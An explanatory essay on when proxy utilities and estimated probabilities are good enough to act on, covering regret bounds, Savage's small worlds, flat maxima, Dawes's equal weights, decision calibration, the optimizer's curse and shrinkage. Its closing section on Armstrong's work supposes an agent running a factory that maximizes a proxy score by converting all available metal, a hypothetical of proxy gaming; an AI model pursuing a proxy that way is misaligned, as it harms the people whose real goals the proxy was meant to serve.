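# When proxy objectives and probability estimates are good enough to act on

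## Targets, proxies and what it means for a choice to match

In decision theory, a proxy is a quantity that a decision-maker uses in place of another that matters more but is harder to measure or compute. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. Proxies for probability are also common. For example, a doctor may use a rough estimate of "one in ten" in place of the probability that a perfect reasoner would calculate from the same symptoms. Economists, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have all asked when relying on proxies leads to good choices, and what goes wrong when it doesn't.

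The standard theory ranks options by expected utility. The decision-maker lists the states the world might be in, takes the value of the option's outcome in each state, multiplies it by the probability of that state and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

The best option a is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of p(s)u(a, s) over all states of the world s. Here u(a, s) is the value of what happens if one chooses a and s is the true state. The *target utility*, u, is the measure of value the decision-maker means to serve. The *target probability*, p, is the probability the decision-maker ought to use by whatever standard they accept. In practice people work with a *proxy utility*, û, which is simpler than u, and a *proxy probability*, p̂, which is the estimate they have.

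### Why anyone uses stand-ins

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a dilemma about how to represent value. A broad utility function, sensitive to everything a person cares about, may be accurate, but nobody can write it down. A narrow one, sensitive only to money or a few other features, is easy to write down but implausible as an account of what the person values. A function can be narrow in several ways. Some leave features out, as a step count leaves out most of health. Some keep all the features but simplify the formula, for example by adding x and y because nobody knows how much weight each deserves. Others measure something else that is believed to rise and fall with what matters.

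Sometimes people can consult the target directly, but doing so takes effort. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of judging whether a language model's answer is factually accurate, which requires a person to check it carefully. OpenAI therefore trains another model to predict human preferences.

Probabilities are no easier. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) built the best-known theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and he acknowledged how demanding it is. A person who fits the theory cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that has a decidable answer, and so could give the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. Savage thought no one could use the full theory to plan a picnic, or even to play chess, where both players can see the whole board.

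The probability p that p̂ estimates can be a credence, a long-run frequency or an objective chance. The credence is the one an ideal reasoner would have on the available evidence. Savage doubted that this picks out a single number, since he believed that two reasonable people with the same information could still disagree. The long-run frequency is how often the event happens in cases of the same kind, and objective chance is the tendency of this particular case to turn out one way or the other. These can differ. A coin that has landed under a cup is usually understood to have a chance of either 0 or 1 of showing heads, while the sensible credence is still one half. An event that happens only once has no long-run frequency unless someone decides which other events count as the same kind. Philosophers still dispute which of the three should guide choice.

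### Three senses of tracking

The *choice set* is the set of options the decision-maker can choose from. *Regret*, which here means a loss rather than an emotion, is the target expected utility of the best option in that set minus that of the option chosen.

A proxy can track its target in three senses, from most to least demanding. It can give the right values, so that each option's proxy score equals its target expected utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary for utility as it is for temperature. It can give the right ranking, even if the scores are wrong. Or it can lead to a choice with low regret, meaning that the option it ranks first is the best or nearly as good, even if it puts the poor options in the wrong order.

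A proxy that gives every option its correct value also ranks the options correctly, and a correct ranking implies zero regret, but neither converse holds. A proxy that ranks sure outcomes correctly can still misrank gambles. For example, if the proxy û is the square of the target u, it ranks nonnegative payoffs in the same order as u. Yet a sure payoff of 10 has a higher expected value than an even chance of 16 or nothing under the target (10 against 8), and a lower one under the proxy (100 against 128).

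The three senses also rest on stronger or weaker assumptions about value. Neth compares several conditions under which maximizing a proxy does harm. One requires a scale of value whose zero and unit are arbitrary, another requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, and the weakest requires only a best state. Measuring the size of a regret requires the scale. This gives "good enough" a usable meaning, because regret can then be compared with the disutility of finding and maximizing the true utility function. On Neth's account, doing so is worthwhile only if that disutility is no greater than the loss from using the proxy.

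The *region of validity* of a proxy is the set of options and circumstances in which choosing by it gives acceptably low regret. For example, early writers on probability ranked gambles by expected winnings, and Savage credits Daniel Bernoulli, in the eighteenth century, with seeing why this works for small stakes and fails for large ones. When the stakes are too small to change a person's wealth much, the curve of utility against wealth is nearly a straight line, so expected cash and expected utility rank gambles in nearly the same way. When the stakes are large, the rankings can differ. A pauper whose lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing can reasonably sell it for 9,000, although its expected value is 10,000. Bernoulli proposed using the logarithm of wealth instead, which works over a wider range but also has limits. Taken literally, it implies that someone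 with a million dollars would be indifferent between keeping it and tossing a coin to end up with either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million, which Savage found preposterous.

Savage made a similar point about statisticians who penalize an estimate by the square of its error. Nobody believes that penalty is right for enormous errors, but he accepted it because such errors are so improbable that the benefit of simplicity outweighs the harm of penalizing them wrongly. This defence is good as long as enormous errors stay improbable, and it weakens once somebody starts picking options from the extremes.

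### Savage's small worlds

A practical model simplifies both the outcomes and the states of the world, and Savage asked when a decision made in such a model agrees with the one a full model would give. In his theory, a person in principle makes a single decision, how to live, by comparing every possible policy across every possible state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous" as a demand on human beings, who instead make decisions within a simplified model, or "small world".

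The states and outcomes of a small world are coarse. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen distinguishes two states, rotten and good, each of which combines 2,048 states of the whole dozen. An outcome in the small world is a gamble in the larger one, which Savage called the grand world. His character Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. These seem to be three certain enjoyments, but the convertible will be worth its fragility only if he gets his long vacation somewhere warm, and buying either car will look like a mistake if a family illness causes a financial emergency.

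He called a small world a *microcosm* if the person's preferences in it obey the axioms of the theory and also yield probabilities and utilities that agree with those of the grand world. In a *pseudo-microcosm* the preferences obey the axioms, but the agreement may be missing. Savage then proved a lopsided result. Utility always carries over: each small-world outcome can take its grand-world expected utility as its value. Probability may fail to. Let g and h be two small-world outcomes, h the better one, and let B be an event in the small world. The probability that the person's small-world preferences yield for B is

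Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where P(B) is the grand-world probability of B, E(h − g) is the average advantage of h over g, and E(h − g | B) is the average advantage if B happens. So Q equals P only if the advantage of one outcome over another is the same, on average, whatever happens in the small world.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a choice. Suppose the convertible is worth 3 to Jones if his vacation comes off and 1 if it doesn't, and the odds of the vacation are even, so the car is worth 2 on average. Jones may take one of two free tickets. The vacation ticket wins him the car if the vacation comes off, so it is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The raffle ticket wins him the car with probability 0.6 in an unrelated draw, so it is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Jones builds a small model using the correct average value of the car, 2, and the correct probability of the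 vacation, 0.5. It values the vacation ticket at 1.0, so he takes the raffle ticket, with a regret of 0.3. His mistake is that the model leaves out how the car's value depends on the vacation. To value the vacation ticket correctly while treating the car as worth 2, he would have to enter the probability of the vacation as 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75.

Savage thought there was little danger of being misled in this way. In an ordinary lottery, the condition plainly holds, because the numbers drawn do not affect what a car is worth to the winner. For the general case, every test he could find required taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he admitted that this was a reason for caution. He also could not give rules for choosing a small world, which he considered a matter of judgement and experience.

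So we can only hope that the model agrees with reality, and later writers disagree about how much this matters. *Making decisions in large worlds* treats the restriction to small worlds as a limit on Bayesian decision theory itself, so that rational choice outside them requires something more. The thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* lists what a small world excludes: uncertainty too vague for a single probability function, options whose consequences the agent cannot specify for every state, and contingencies the agent never foresaw. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) regards an expected-utility analysis as only an argument by analogy, which compares the problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance and may or may not be cogent.

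Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, starts from the decision-maker's own suspicion that the model is incomplete, rather than using the grand world as a standard. In his axioms, a good outcome is worth more than an act that appears, in the model, to deliver it in every state, and the gap is larger the less the person trusts the model. This is closer to how people treat their models. But the gap measures distrust, and a person can distrust a model that would have led to the right choice.

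### Three programmes

In another invented case, this time with errors in the numbers, a foundation can fund one programme. The programme will either succeed and bring its payoff or fail and yield 0.

| Programme | True probability | True payoff | Target expected utility | Estimated probability | Estimated payoff | Proxy expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.88 | 10 | 8.8 |
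| B | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 300 | 6 | 0.05 | 300 | 15 |

When the foundation can choose only A or B, the proxy gets both values slightly wrong but ranks them correctly, so the foundation picks A and its regret is zero. When C is added, the proxy scores it far above the other two, so the foundation picks C. C's target expected utility is 6 and A's is 9, so the regret is 9 − 6 = 3.

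The estimates for A and B have not changed. The probability estimate for C is off by 0.03, not much more than the 0.02 error for A, but because the payoffs differ, the error for C amounts to 9 units of expected utility (0.03 × 300) and the error for A to only 0.2 (0.02 × 10). An estimate of 0.03 for C, one percentage point too high, would have been enough to rank it first, with 9 units against 8.8. The foundation still gains 6 units over funding nothing. Neth distinguishes loss relative to the best option from loss relative to the status quo, and a decision-maker who looked only at the status quo would see no failure here.

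### What selection does to a proxy

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a decision-maker selects options for a high proxy score, measured, for example, by the number of candidates searched. The small increase in pressure from two programmes to three raised the winning proxy score from 8.8 to 15 but lowered the winner's target value from 9 to 6. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which further gains on the proxy lower the target value, as in this example.

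To foresee this outcome, the foundation would probably have checked its estimates for *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities or estimates match what happens on average when people give them. An estimator is calibrated at 0.88 if about 88 in 100 of the programmes it rates at 0.88 succeed. Any such check relies on a *reference distribution*, the mix of options on which someone checked the proxy or which ordinary behaviour would produce. If the foundation's records consist of programmes like A and B, they may show excellent calibration and still have poor *coverage*, meaning that the reference distribution poorly represents the options that optimization will select. It also matters whether the quantities involved are *heavy-tailed*, with extreme values far more common than under a normal or exponential distribution, because a few options can then account for most of the available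 value or most of the error.

A *Goodhart failure* is a case in which selecting for the proxy stops serving the target or harms it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who had monetary policy in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it, so the winner's score tends to overstate its value.
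- Extremal: selection moves into extreme cases, where the relation between proxy and target that held in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Causal: the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the target.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, act on the proxy or on the choice in ways that defeat its purpose.

These kinds of failure often occur together, and one bad pick rarely shows which kind caused it. The failure is regressional if the 0.05 for programme C is ordinary noise, and extremal if the estimator is systematically wrong about long shots. The difference affects what to do next, because Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid regressional failure, whereas a better model would fix an extremal failure caused by too simple a model.

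Views on how far to rely on û and p̂ fall into six broad groups. The first holds that small errors do little harm, so a person with decent estimates can maximize. The second, held by statisticians and decision analysts who worry about the optimizer's curse (the tendency of the highest estimate to be too high), is that estimates should be corrected before they are compared. The third is that an objective that omits something of value eventually fails if one pursues it hard enough. Some conclude from this that one should optimize the proxy only up to a point, which is the fourth view, and others that one should revise it along the way, which is the fifth. The sixth is that there may be no complete u or exact p for a proxy to match.

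## The view that small errors cost little

The case for maximizing with decent estimates rests on a short proof. Suppose the decision-maker has the right probabilities, and the proxy utility of every option in the choice set is within ε of its target utility. Let a* be the best option by the target and â the option with the highest proxy score. Then

u(a*) ≤ û(a*) + ε ≤ û(â) + ε ≤ u(â) + 2ε

The two outer steps hold because the proxy is within ε of the true objective, and the middle one holds because no option has a higher proxy score than â. So the regret is at most 2ε. It reaches 2ε only when the proxy underrates the best option by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε. The bound is the same for a million options as for two, so more optimization pressure doesn't raise it as long as the proxy stays within ε for every option.

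Errors in probability fit into the same argument. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a programme that either succeeds or fails, it is just the error in the probability of success. Suppose each option's estimated distribution over outcomes is within δ of the target one, and let R be the range of the target utility, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. At worst, an error of δ moves that much probability from the best outcome to the worst, or the other way, which changes the expected utility by Rδ. Each option's proxy expected utility is then within ε + Rδ of the target one, and by the same proof

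regret ≤ 2(ε + Rδ)

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for software agents that choose which candidate program to run.

When the foundation from the previous section can fund only A or B, ε is 1, because it estimates B's payoff at 15 instead of 16. The largest error in probability, δ, is 0.02, and payoffs range from 0 to 16, so R is 16. The bound is 2(1 + 16 × 0.02) = 2.64, so the programme the foundation chooses is worth at least 6.36 when the best is worth 9. Once C is available, δ rises to 0.03 and R to 300, and the bound becomes 2(1 + 300 × 0.03) = 20, which is useless because the foundation would lose only 9 by funding nothing.

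A tighter bound on regret is the sum of two errors: the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option and the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. For the three programmes this is 0.2 + 9 = 9.2, which is still more than would be lost by funding nothing. *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a forum post about the same kind of result, advises scoring low when in doubt, because underrating an option does no harm unless it is one of the best.

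### Errors over a sequence of decisions

Often one choice shapes the situation in which the next arises. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process. At each of H steps, the decision-maker observes a state, acts, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study what happens when someone plans such a sequence with a slightly wrong model. If the model gets each reward wrong by at most ε, and each distribution over next states wrong by at most δ in total variation, then it misjudges the total reward of any plan by at most

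Hε + δH(H − 1)/2

The plan that looks best in the model has a regret of at most twice this amount.

Errors about rewards add up, at ε per step. Errors about where an action leads are worse, because a model that predicts the wrong state can be wrong about every reward that follows. A mistake at the first step can make H − 1 later rewards wrong, a mistake at the next step H − 2, and so on, which gives the H(H − 1)/2. If the model's rewards are exact and δ is 0.01, its estimate of a ten-step plan's value can be off by at most 0.45 out of a possible 10. For a hundred steps, the limit is 49.5 out of 100. The bound on regret is twice that, or 99 out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

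Lobel and Parr showed that this formula, a version of the "simulation lemma" that Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, overstates the possible error over long horizons because it counts the same misplaced probability more than once. The real and predicted distributions overlap by at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps, which lowers the largest possible error over a hundred steps to about 36.6. They also proved that no smaller bound holds without further assumptions. Their worst case is a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but which the model wrongly predicts has a small chance of leading to a state with no reward and no exit.

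In many real processes, errors grow more slowly than that. If a wrong step affects only the next few rewards, the error grows in proportion to H rather than H². The same is true when the only reward comes at the end, as in the bound that Lee and colleagues prove, because the total reward at stake doesn't grow with the length of the process. Still, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some researchers who train agents inside learned models keep simulated runs to fewer than ten steps to limit compounding errors. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes bad long-run predictions to the loss functions used in training. The theory requires a small total variation error at each step, but this is hard to measure or minimize directly, so people may be training their models to reduce the wrong kind of error.

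### Flat maxima

These bounds cover the worst case, and decision analysts have long known that ordinary losses can be much smaller. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) looked at experiments that pay subjects for accurate answers to encourage them to answer as well as they can. They found that bad answers reduce the payment very little.

In one example, a subject states a probability q that an event has occurred, and receives 1 − (1 − q)² if it has and 1 − q² if it hasn't. Subjects maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they actually believe. But a subject who believes 0.5 and reports 0.6 lowers the expected payment only from 0.75 to 0.74. In general, the expected loss is the square of the difference between the reported and believed probabilities, so small misreports reduce the expected payment very little.

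Another subject has to say which of two lights is brighter, and answers "the first" whenever its probability of being brighter exceeds some cutoff. If both kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the best cutoff is 1/2. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that, if all probabilities are equally common, a subject using any cutoff from 1/4 to 3/4 loses at most 8% of the best expected payment. Even a subject who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial loses no more than 12%.

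Small errors cause little loss because a curve is level at its peak. When the possible responses form a continuum, moving slightly away from the best one lowers the expected value roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. When there are only two possible answers, a slightly wrong cutoff changes the answer only in cases near the right cutoff, where both answers are worth nearly the same. Flat maxima therefore add to the 2ε bound, in which the worst loss is proportional to the error.

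Von Winterfeldt and Edwards thought the result should dismay decision theorists, themselves included, because it makes exact probabilities and payoffs unimportant. They also thought it might explain how the world functions despite so much bad decision-making. But percentages make careless choices look better than they are. Someone who ignores the lights and tosses a coin still earns two thirds of the best expected payment. Looking at the lights can add only the remaining third, and an 8% loss is about a quarter of that. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also pointed out that a 1% loss on a huge decision is still a huge loss. Flatness also doesn't help when the options include one like programme C, which isn't a slight variation on A or B.

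### Adding up the right variables

The best-known evidence that crude proxies can work comes from prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared ways of combining several measurements into one forecast. A *proper* linear model is a weighted sum with weights fitted to give the best predictions. An *improper* one uses weights chosen some other way, which may be equal, set to imitate an expert's judgments, or even random, as long as each variable counts in the right direction.

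He reported five datasets. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used the 11 scores of a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. In two others, students at Illinois and students at Oregon used ten variables to predict the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students. In the fourth, the models used test scores, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict the ratings that Oregon faculty later gave to 111 graduate students. In the fifth, subjects estimated the values an experimenter had given to ellipses, which depended on products of their size, eccentricity and greyness. The figures are correlations with the true outcome. Those for "fitted weights" come from testing the regression on cases outside the sample used to fit it.

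| Prediction | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

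Equal weights beat the human judges every time. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four comparisons, although two of those three use the same students. Dawes explained that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it, and that changing the weights in a weighted sum usually doesn't change the result much. Fitted weights are also unstable in small samples. He said they need 15 or 20 cases per variable, which is consistent with their one clear win, on the psychiatric data, which had nearly 80 cases per variable.

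Dawes stated that the choice of weights matters little only if the variables are not negatively correlated. If X and Y have equal variance and are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at −0.8, the two sums don't correlate at all. Selection tends to create such negative correlations. A school that admits applicants on test scores plus grades has few students who are low on both, so among those it admits, high scores tend to go with lower grades. Dawes mentioned this as a difficulty for studies of admitted students, and it is also a difficulty for anyone who wants to use equal weights to choose among finalists.

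Robyn Dawes's most practical example of equal weighting was the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. The police wanted a hollow-point bullet for its stopping power, and civil-liberties and minority groups opposed it as too injurious. Two psychologists, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those dimensions. They then weighted stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders equally. The bullet that scored best had more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it. The case is weaker evidence for equal weights than it seems, because a bullet that is better on every count beats the standard one under any weights.

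### Getting the choice right without getting the numbers right

Critics told Dawes that a correlation ignores how serious particular mistakes are, such as turning away a good applicant. He answered that a school with a fixed number of places only needs to find the best applicants, which a good ranking does. He was right about what the school needs, but its choice depends on the order near the top, and a correlation averages over all the applicants.

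Lee and colleagues prove that a proxy within ε of the target still picks the best option if that option leads the runner-up by more than 2ε. In the foundation's choice between A and B, the errors of 0.2 and 0.5 totaled 0.7, which was too small to close the gap of 1.

They trained a model on 5,000 pairs of machine-learning programs to predict which of the two would score higher when run. It was right for 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, and for 95.2% of the 38% about which it was most confident. Three automated research agents then used its predictions instead of running most of their candidate programs or asking a general-purpose language model. Their mean task time fell by a factor of between 4.4 and 7.5, while their mean scores rose or stayed within 0.01 of their previous values. When the agents used a cruder selector that was right for about 56% of pairs, all three scored lower. The result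 supports the view that small errors do little harm, but all 26 tasks had appeared in the model's training data.

Probability forecasts can also be wrong in harmless ways. Suppose a doctor treats any patient whose forecast risk is above 0.5. Half the patients have a forecast of 0.6 and half of 0.8, but the true risk is 0.7 in both groups. The forecasts are miscalibrated, but the doctor still treats everyone, as she should, and correctly predicts how many will be ill. The same forecasts would lead a colleague who treats only above 0.75 to treat the second group when he shouldn't.

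Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turned this into a definition. Take a class of loss functions, which give the cost of each action under each outcome, together with the decision rules that are optimal for those losses if the forecasts are true. The forecasts are *decision calibrated* for the class if, for every loss function ℓ and every rule in it,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, a)] = E[ℓ(Y, a)]

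where a is the action the rule selects from the forecast, Ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast, and Y is the real outcome. In other words, the loss that people expect from trusting the forecasts is the loss they get, on average. It follows that nobody in the class can do better by acting on the forecasts as though they had another member's losses.

Decision calibration takes much less data to achieve than full calibration when decision-makers choose among a limited number of actions. Full calibration has to hold separately for every distinct forecast, and the data needed to check it grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues gave a procedure for decision calibration whose need for data grows only polynomially. It searches for a division of the forecasts by action that exposes the largest average error, shifts the forecasts to remove that error,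 and repeats. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

One test of a procedure for correcting forecasts used images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. Before correction, a hospital using the forecasts to decide whether to treat would usually have suffered much greater losses than they predicted. After correction, the expected and actual losses almost matched, but the decisions improved only slightly. The forecast errors had mainly distorted the hospital's estimate of its losses, which is roughly what someone who believes in flat maxima would expect.

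The guarantee holds only on average over a population, not necessarily for an individual patient. It also compares a decision-maker only with others who see the same forecasts. A forecaster who gives every patient the average risk is perfectly decision calibrated, but those forecasts don't help in deciding which patients to treat.

### Whether the proxy is close everywhere

Many people have pursued a proxy and got something bad, which seems hard to reconcile with this view. The optimist can reply that those proxies were not close to their targets. Over the amounts farmers normally use, for example, crop yield rises roughly in proportion to fertilizer. At fifty times the normal amount, that relationship would predict an enormous harvest, but the fertilizer would kill the crop. The optimist would therefore attribute Goodhart failures to poor generalization rather than poor approximation. The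 proxy is accurate in a familiar range, and the search for high scores leads outside it.

This reply is sound, but it means the theorem applies to far fewer cases. The bound holds only if the proxy is close to the true value for every option in the choice set, including options nobody has examined, and a small error in a formula can be a large error in value. If a proxy gets the weight on some quantity wrong by 0.01 per unit, it is off by 0.1 when there are 10 units and by 10 when there are 1,000. Limiting the options therefore strengthens the optimist's guarantee as much as improving the proxy does.

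A few errors can be enough to ruin a decision. Suppose one of a thousand mining sites holds gold worth 10 and the rest hold nothing. An appraiser who values the gold at 8 and everything else at zero still sends the company to the right site. Another appraiser values the gold correctly but puts 12 on one worthless site, so the company digs there and finds nothing, even though he was right about the other 999. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* draws the same distinction between misjudging the value of good options, which does little harm, and giving bad options a high value. The proxy must not overrate the options it rates highest, because those are the ones the decision-maker will choose. One commenter on the post objects that a uniform bound on error is therefore unrealistic, and that a small average error is more plausible but doesn't protect a maximizer nearly as well.

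A model can also be close to the truth by a measure that has little to do with the choice being made. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which a model must describe a program's entire log, where one entry records success and ten others record irrelevant events. The better program succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 30%, but the irrelevant events are rare for the better program and common for the worse one. If the model must use a single rate for all of a program's entries, the best fit is about 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one. Choosing the program with the higher rate then always selects the worse one, with a regret of 0.5.

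The probability half of the bound has a further weakness because it depends on R. If utilities have no upper limit, neither does Rδ, however small δ is. The results for sequences of decisions and for approximate decision calibration also assume bounded stakes. Suppose programme C is replaced with one that has a 0.0002 chance of paying 30,000, which is worth the same 6 units. If that chance is estimated at 0.0003, the programme scores 9 and ranks above A, which scores 8.8. This change in ranking takes an error of one in ten thousand, compared with one in a hundred before.

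Relative accuracy would avoid the problem. If payoffs are never negative and every estimated probability of a payoff is within 10% of the true one, the option with the highest estimated value is worth at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, as much as the best option, however large the payoffs. But this accuracy is hard to achieve for rare events. Estimating a chance of one in ten thousand with a typical error of 10% requires seeing the event about a hundred times, which takes about a million trials.

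## The view that estimates should be corrected before they are compared

Suppose each option's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if one could repeat it many times. If someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will still be too high on average, because that option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper. They proposed correcting each estimate for its unreliability and then choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate.

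The proof is as short as the one for the 2ε bound, and a* is again the best option and â the one with the highest estimate. Since û(â) is at least û(a*), and u(â) is at most u(a*),

û(â) − u(â) ≥ û(a*) − u(a*)

The left-hand side is the disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of one particular option, and this error averages zero. The disappointment therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors sometimes give the wrong option the highest estimate.

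Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If they differ in value, the average overestimate is smaller, but not by as much as the 2006 paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the wrong figures to an error in their simulation.

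| Gap between the true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment, as first published | Average disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of 2, the decision-maker nearly always chooses the best option but still overestimates its value. Considering more options increases the disappointment, which is about 2 with thirty equally good options, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

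The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, and that the decision may still be fine. If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But people also use that estimate to decide whether to go ahead with the option. A company with three worthless projects that cost 0.5 each would expect 0.85 from the apparent winner, and so would pay for it.

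Averaging over many decisions doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing the higher estimate. In Gelman's example, chance determines which of several situations a person will be in, and each situation offers two options. Someone who values the whole decision tree by taking the higher estimate in every situation and averaging the results will overvalue it, because the bias is upward in every situation. If the two options are always equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate is about 0.56 in each situation and therefore also overall.

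### Shrinking towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's correction starts from what options of this kind are usually worth. Suppose their true values have a mean of m and a variance of τ², and the estimate V has an error variance of σ². If both distributions are normal, the expected true value given the estimate is

m + (V − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is how much of the estimate's distance from the prior mean, m, to keep. It is near 1 for an accurate estimate and near 0 for a noisy one. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards m.

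When estimates differ in reliability, shrinking them toward the prior mean can reverse their ranking. Suppose the prior mean is 5 and the prior variance is 4. Option X has an estimate of 9 with an error variance of 1, so its corrected value is 5 + 4 × 4/5 = 8.2. Option Y has an estimate of 14 with an error variance of 12, so its corrected value is 5 + 9 × 4/16 = 7.25. Y's estimate is 5 higher than X's, but choosing Y loses 0.95 on average, even though Y still has about a 31% chance of being the better option. Y would rank ahead of X only if its estimate exceeded 17.8.

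If the prior is right, correcting the estimates also removes the average disappointment. Each corrected value is the expected true value given all the evidence in the estimates, so using those estimates to choose an option adds no bias.

One can often estimate the prior from earlier cases. If past estimates had an error variance of 1 but a total variance of 5, real differences between the options must account for the other 4. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a method of this kind in simulations and on real data at Meta Platforms. The method removed more bias than existing ones, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

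Shrinkage may not stop the foundation from choosing programme C, which had an estimated 5% chance of paying 300. Suppose the foundation knows that such long shots succeed 2% of the time on average. If it moves its estimate halfway towards that figure, C has a 3.5% chance and an expected value of 10.5, which still beats A's 8.8. A has the higher expected value only if the foundation gives its own estimate less than about 31% of the weight. The foundation therefore needs to know how noisy its estimates of long shots are, as well as how often long shots succeed.

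### When nobody knows which estimates are reliable

The decision-maker may not know which estimates are noisy. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found in 2012 that, if reliability varies enough, the top performer may have lower expected ability than someone with a more modest score, because an extreme score is then evidence that luck played a large part.

Suppose the prior mean is still 5 and the prior variance is still 4, but half of all estimates have an error variance of 1, the other half have an error variance of 96, and nothing marks which is which. An estimate of 9 is about equally likely to come from either group, so the expected true value is about 6.7. An estimate of 14 almost certainly comes from the noisy group, because a reliable estimate would rarely be that far from the mean, so the expected true value is only about 5.4.

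Applying the same shrinkage to both estimates would leave their order unchanged and lead to the wrong choice. A Bayesian who knew how the two groups were mixed would choose correctly. Bayesian correction can therefore handle unequal reliability, but the prior has to describe the errors as well as the options. This could matter when a charity compares a programme backed by a randomized trial with one backed by a speculative argument.

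### Uncertainty about the target utility

A decision-maker can also be unsure of the target utility. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes giving an agent a probability distribution over possible utility functions and having it maximize their average. He claims that no Goodhart problem remains if the distribution properly accounts for all our uncertainty.

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* begins with a case in which uncertainty about u does not change what the agent does. If the error u − û is as likely to be any given function as its negative, the possible errors cancel and the agent maximizes û. But people who worry about Goodhart's law also know that maximizing û would leave them worse off than some default policy would. This rules out more than half of the possible errors, and the rest no longer cancel.

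In this example, which uses invented numbers, a factory is supposed to make nails but is scored on the number of straight pieces of metal it produces. The agent running it can leave it idle (a proxy score of 0), produce moderately (5) or turn all the metal it can get into straight pieces (10). The proxy is exact for the first two policies. For the third it is off by 20 in an unknown direction, so the true value is either 30 or −10, and the average is 10. The agent chooses the third. If it then learns that this policy is worse than standing idle, it knows the true value is −10 and produces moderately instead.

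One commenter objected that such an agent would find another policy that scores nearly as well. If the factory has a second way of using up all the metal, with a score of 9.9 and its own unknown error of 20 in either direction, that policy's expected true value is 9.9, so the agent chooses it. Knowing that one extreme policy is bad helps only if the agent also knows that similar policies tend to be bad for the same reason. Armstrong says that a good utility function requires more information, but he shows that even a vague suspicion of the proxy can change what an agent should do.

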